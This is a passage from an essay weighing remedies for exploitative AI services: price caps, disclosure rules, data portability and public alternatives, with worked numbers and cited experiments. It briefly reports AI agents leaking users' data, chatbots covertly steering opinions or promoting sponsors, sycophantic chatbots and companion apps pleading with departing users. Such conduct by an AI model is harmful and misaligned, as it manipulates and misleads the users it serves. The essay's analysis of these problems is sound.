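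An average loss of $1 may also be misleading. If one user in 10,000 loses $10,000 because her private conversations become public, and everyone else loses nothing, the average is still $1. With a billion users, that would be 100,000 people, and paying every user $1 a year would match the average loss but do very little for them. Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026) reports a leak of users' data. The risk of a leak grows with the time a company keeps the data, and five years is about 60 times as long as 30 days.

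## Whether such exchanges should be banned, changed or left alone

A law that made AI companies delete chats after 30 days would reduce the damage from leaks and would be very unlikely to make a company shut down its chatbot. A law against charging the student $90 for her tutor is riskier, because the operator might stop selling to her.

So even if the $90 price wrongs her, we still have to ask what anyone else may do about it. The state has milder options than a ban. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of commercial surrogacy typically want the law either to prohibit the contracts or to refuse to enforce them. A court could likewise refuse to enforce the lonely man's one-year companion contract. He could go on paying month by month, but the operator couldn't hold him to the rest of the year.

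### The case against interference

People are open to exploitation because they lack something, and banning the exchange doesn't give it to them. Wood warns that a ban may end up "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate than being exploited". If the state bans the sale of an overpriced AI assistant to a blind user, she still can't read her letters.

There is also an argument from rights against a ban. In the encyclopedia's example, a seller charges disaster victims $12 for a bottle of water. He arguably violates nobody's rights, even if he acts badly, and some people think only harm or a rights violation can justify state intervention. If the state can't force him to sell water, it may seem irrational to forbid a sale that both sides want.

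But a minimum wage works this way. Employers don't have to hire anyone, yet the law forbids some jobs that people would accept, in the hope that employers will offer better ones. Whether that is irrational depends on how employers respond.

Both arguments also apply only to deals that the user benefits from and agrees to, so they do not justify training on the chats of people who never knew they could refuse.

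### Calling a deal wrong and leaving it alone

Faraci argues that a deal can be wrong even when outsiders should allow it. The operator could charge a fair price, but an outsider may only be able to allow the $90 sale or stop it.

He discusses a man who will take a drowning swimmer into his boat only for $10,000. If nobody else can rescue the swimmer or make the man lower his price, others should surely let the deal happen, but the man may still be doing something wrong.

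This seems right about the boat, but Faraci assumes that any intervention would end the offer, and he acknowledges that critics of sweatshops may dispute this. One version of his view also says that nobody may force people to do what they are free not to do. A price cap needn't break that rule, since the operator could still refuse to sell. If the operator would keep selling at a fair price, Faraci's argument gives a regulator little reason not to impose a cap.

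### When a price cap helps

According to the encyclopedia, Wertheimer's strategic argument concerns someone with a monopoly, such as the only person who can rescue you. If the law forbids an exorbitant fee, that person may prefer a reasonable fee to none.

Suppose a regulator caps the tutor's price at $55 a month. If serving the student costs the operator $10, it still makes $45, so it keeps selling, and her gain rises from $10 to $45. If serving her costs $60, the operator would lose $5 at the capped price, so it stops selling and she loses her $10 gain.

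| Rule | Student's gain if serving her costs $10 | Student's gain if serving her costs $60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap (price $90) | $10 | $10 |
| Cap of $75 | $25 | $25 |
| Cap of $55 | $45 | $0 |

A regulator that doesn't know the cost could choose the looser cap of $75, which helps her whether the cost is high or low. On average, the $55 cap is better for her than no cap if the chance of the lower cost is above 22%, but better than the $75 cap only if that chance is above 56%. Even then, the regulator might prefer $75, because losing a tutor just before exams could hurt her more than saving another $20 a month would help.

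To do better than this, the regulator has to find out the lowest price the operator would accept. The operator knows this price but has an incentive to exaggerate it. Personalised prices could reveal it. If the operator sells the same tutor to other students for $40, it probably doesn't need $60 from this one, unless the $40 is a temporary offer that loses money.

Besides the cost of serving each student, the regulator needs to estimate how many new students the lower price would attract. Suppose serving each student costs $10 and the operator must also recover $1 million a month in fixed costs. A $55 cap would raise the number of subscribers it needs to break even from 12,500 to about 22,200. With 15,000 subscribers, the operator would lose $325,000 a month, even though each subscription would bring in more than the cost of serving that student.

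The strategic argument fails in a highly competitive market, because sellers can't offer better terms without losing money. If several companies sell tutors for $20 and only just cover their costs, a cap of $15 would drive them out of the market. The regulator has to work out whether a price is high because the operator has little competition or because the service is expensive to provide, and students can't tell the difference.

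Costs also change quickly. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulated how pricing algorithms respond when costs fall. In one simulation with two similar firms, one passed on 56% of its cost reduction as a lower price and the other passed on 44%. If real markets behave like this, users won't automatically get the full benefit of cheaper AI, and a cap based on last year's costs will soon be too high.

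A regulator could avoid estimating costs by forbidding operators to raise the price for existing subscribers. That would have protected the student whose tutor went from $20 to $90 just before her exams. But *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) shows that a firm may respond to a rule that restricts only price increases by starting with a higher price, so that it can still choose between high and low prices later. In its model, consumers gain on average if the rule leaves expected prices unchanged and lose if it raises them. Prices in Germany appear to have risen after such a reform. The tutor's operator might likewise charge $90 from September.

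### Users who don't know that better terms exist

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. It can't justify a ban that leaves the student with no tutor, since that would do her no good. The encyclopedia suggests that a softer form of paternalism might justify some interference, because people who know enough to accept only deals that benefit them may still not know that less exploitative ones are available.

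The students who heard only about the $90 plan after failing a practice test are in this position. A law requiring the operator to show them the $20 plan as well would leave the choice to them. The main risk is that the operator would scrap the cheaper plan to avoid advertising it.

### Whether disclosure changes what people do

The clearest effect on purchases comes from an experiment in *Bargaining with Algorithms* (Porat, 2024), which offered people a $10 gift card in up to four rounds. The price started at $7, and an algorithm raised it by $1 after each purchase and lowered it by $1 after each refusal. Some participants learned at the start that their decisions might affect later prices.

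In the second round, these participants bought the card 20.5 percentage points less often than people who had seen no notice and were playing their last round. In the third round the gap was 11.1 points. They were apparently holding out for a lower price, sometimes at a cost. When the second-round price was no higher than what the card was worth to them, 55% turned it down, compared with 24.1% of the other group.

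The notice probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people playing their last round had no later price to bring down. Porat also made everyone look at the notice, and 96% answered a question about it correctly, but few shoppers would read one so carefully.

Other participants could also stop the algorithm from using a decision to buy or refuse when it set later prices. They tended to allow this after refusing to buy but were more likely to block it after buying, which kept the next price from rising. Porat (2026), in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms*, argues that requiring sellers to disclose this kind of pricing may make people worse off overall, while rights to delete data or opt out of its collection could make them better off.

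The OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers*, an older laboratory experiment in Ireland and Chile, had less encouraging results. Notices did little to help people recognise or understand personalised prices, and the researchers couldn't confirm any effect on purchases. Porat's notice may have worked better because it gave people a way to get a better price. New York's compulsory notice gives buyers no such help. According to TechSpot's *Online shoppers in New York are seeing a new warning*, retailers complained in a lawsuit that the notice doesn't distinguish discounts from harmful practices, but a judge refused to block the law.

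Uncertainty can also hurt buyers. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which 610 people could use a helpful AI system if they shared personal data, which might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. Participants who didn't know how likely a leak was bargained less hard and got worse deals. A notice saying only that a price might be personalized could have the same effect.

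Companies can also disclose what a chatbot is trying to do. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required them to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such disclosure on 1,500 British adults, who each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it.

| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
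| --- | --- |
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no real difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. They did learn something new from the instructions, including that the chatbot was supposed to hide its aim. The experiment was about political opinions, and people may react differently when shopping. Still, an operator could similarly display any instruction it gives its tutor not to mention the $20 plan. An operator that had to publish such an instruction would probably delete it, which would help even the students who never read notices.

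Salvi and colleagues found that "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference, perhaps because the labels showed which products were sponsored but not how the chatbot was promoting them. Some chatbots even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Warnings may do even less for people who want a chatbot's approval. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. People who were warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it slightly less, and were slightly less inclined to use it again, than people who saw no warning. But they were about as sure that they were in the right, and no more willing to make amends. A similar warning on a companion app might persuade some users to leave but do little for those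 who stay.

### Removing the vulnerability

Wood suggests that the state could give people resources so that they no longer have to accept bad terms. In the encyclopedia's example, workers with an adequate safety net would be less likely to take sweatshop jobs.

For the student, this could mean that her college reopens its tutoring centre or runs a free tutor on an open model, which anyone can download. Suppose the college's tutor is worth only $20 a month to her. She would pay at most $80 for the operator's tutor, so the operator could no longer charge her $90. Even if the operator stopped selling, she would keep a $20 gain, twice what she has now. A cap can't guarantee that, and the college doesn't need to know the operator's costs.

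But somebody has to pay for the alternative. If the college spends $30 a month per student on tutoring that each student values at $20, giving them the money would help them more. An alternative also helps a user less if she can't transfer her history to it.

Portable data would solve that problem for the woman whose assistant blocked downloads. She gained $50 a month from the upgrade, but could have gained $75 by taking her history to a rival. If the law restored her right to download her history, the operator would have to cut its price from $50 to $25 to match the rival's offer, so she could benefit even if she never used the right.

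LPE Project's *Surveillance Pricing* argues that even an outright ban on the practice would leave underlying problems. That seems right for captive users, because an operator that had to charge everyone the same price could still charge all of its blind users too much.

### How the remedies compare

People who disagree about what makes exploitation wrong have reason to support different remedies.

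| Remedy | What it changes | Who has most reason to support it | How the user could still lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | What she knows | Ferguson; soft paternalists | She has nowhere else to go |
| Price cap | The division of the gains | Wertheimer; Valdman | The operator stops selling |
| Ban on personalised prices | What the price may depend on | Locke; Steinberg | The single price is too high for her |
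| Portable data and easy exit | What leaving costs her | Vrousalis; Zimmerman | She has no rival to move to |
| Ad-free paid option | What she pays with | Defenders of advertising-funded services | She can't afford the fee |
| Legal duty of loyalty | Whose interests the assistant serves | Goodin | Sponsors stop funding free advice |
| Public or open alternative | What she has if she refuses | Wood; Roemer; Sample | The alternative is poor |

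Someone who accepts the nonworseness claim could support disclosure, portable data or a public alternative, because none of these forbids a sale that both sides want. Steiner would also support compensation if an unlawful act had removed the user's better option.

A ban on personalised prices would shut out two of the five buyers, those who value the service least. A milder rule can also shut some buyers out. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) models a rule under which sellers may personalise prices as long as protected groups face the same range of prices. Buyers who value the product moderately gain, but some who value it less can no longer buy it.

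An ad-free plan removes the advertisements, but the operator may still want to keep people talking so that they renew. A high fee also leaves poorer users with little choice, as it does with "consent or pay". A rule against pleading with users who have said goodbye would deal with the problem more directly. The woman who stayed 20 minutes too long would gain a dollar a night, and the operator would lose a cent. The operator would still earn 2 cents from the first 40 minutes, so it would have little reason to withdraw the app. It is therefore safer to use the strategic argument for banning a tactic like this than for capping a price.

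A duty of loyalty would protect even users who aren't suspicious of the advice they get. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest separating a chatbot's recommendations from its operator's commercial aims and having independent auditors check its instructions. Companies could do some of the checking themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Price is Right* (2026), which drew on consultations with companies, recommends testing pricing algorithms for bias and setting internal limits on the data they use. But a company that profits from steering people has little reason to look hard for it, so enforcing a duty of loyalty would probably require outside auditors.

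Portable data and public alternatives take time to build, and some users can't wait. When the blind user's only other option disappeared, the operator raised its price from $20 to $55 although its costs hadn't changed. A temporary cap at or a little above $20 would be fairly safe in her case, because the operator was willing to serve her at that price when it had a rival.
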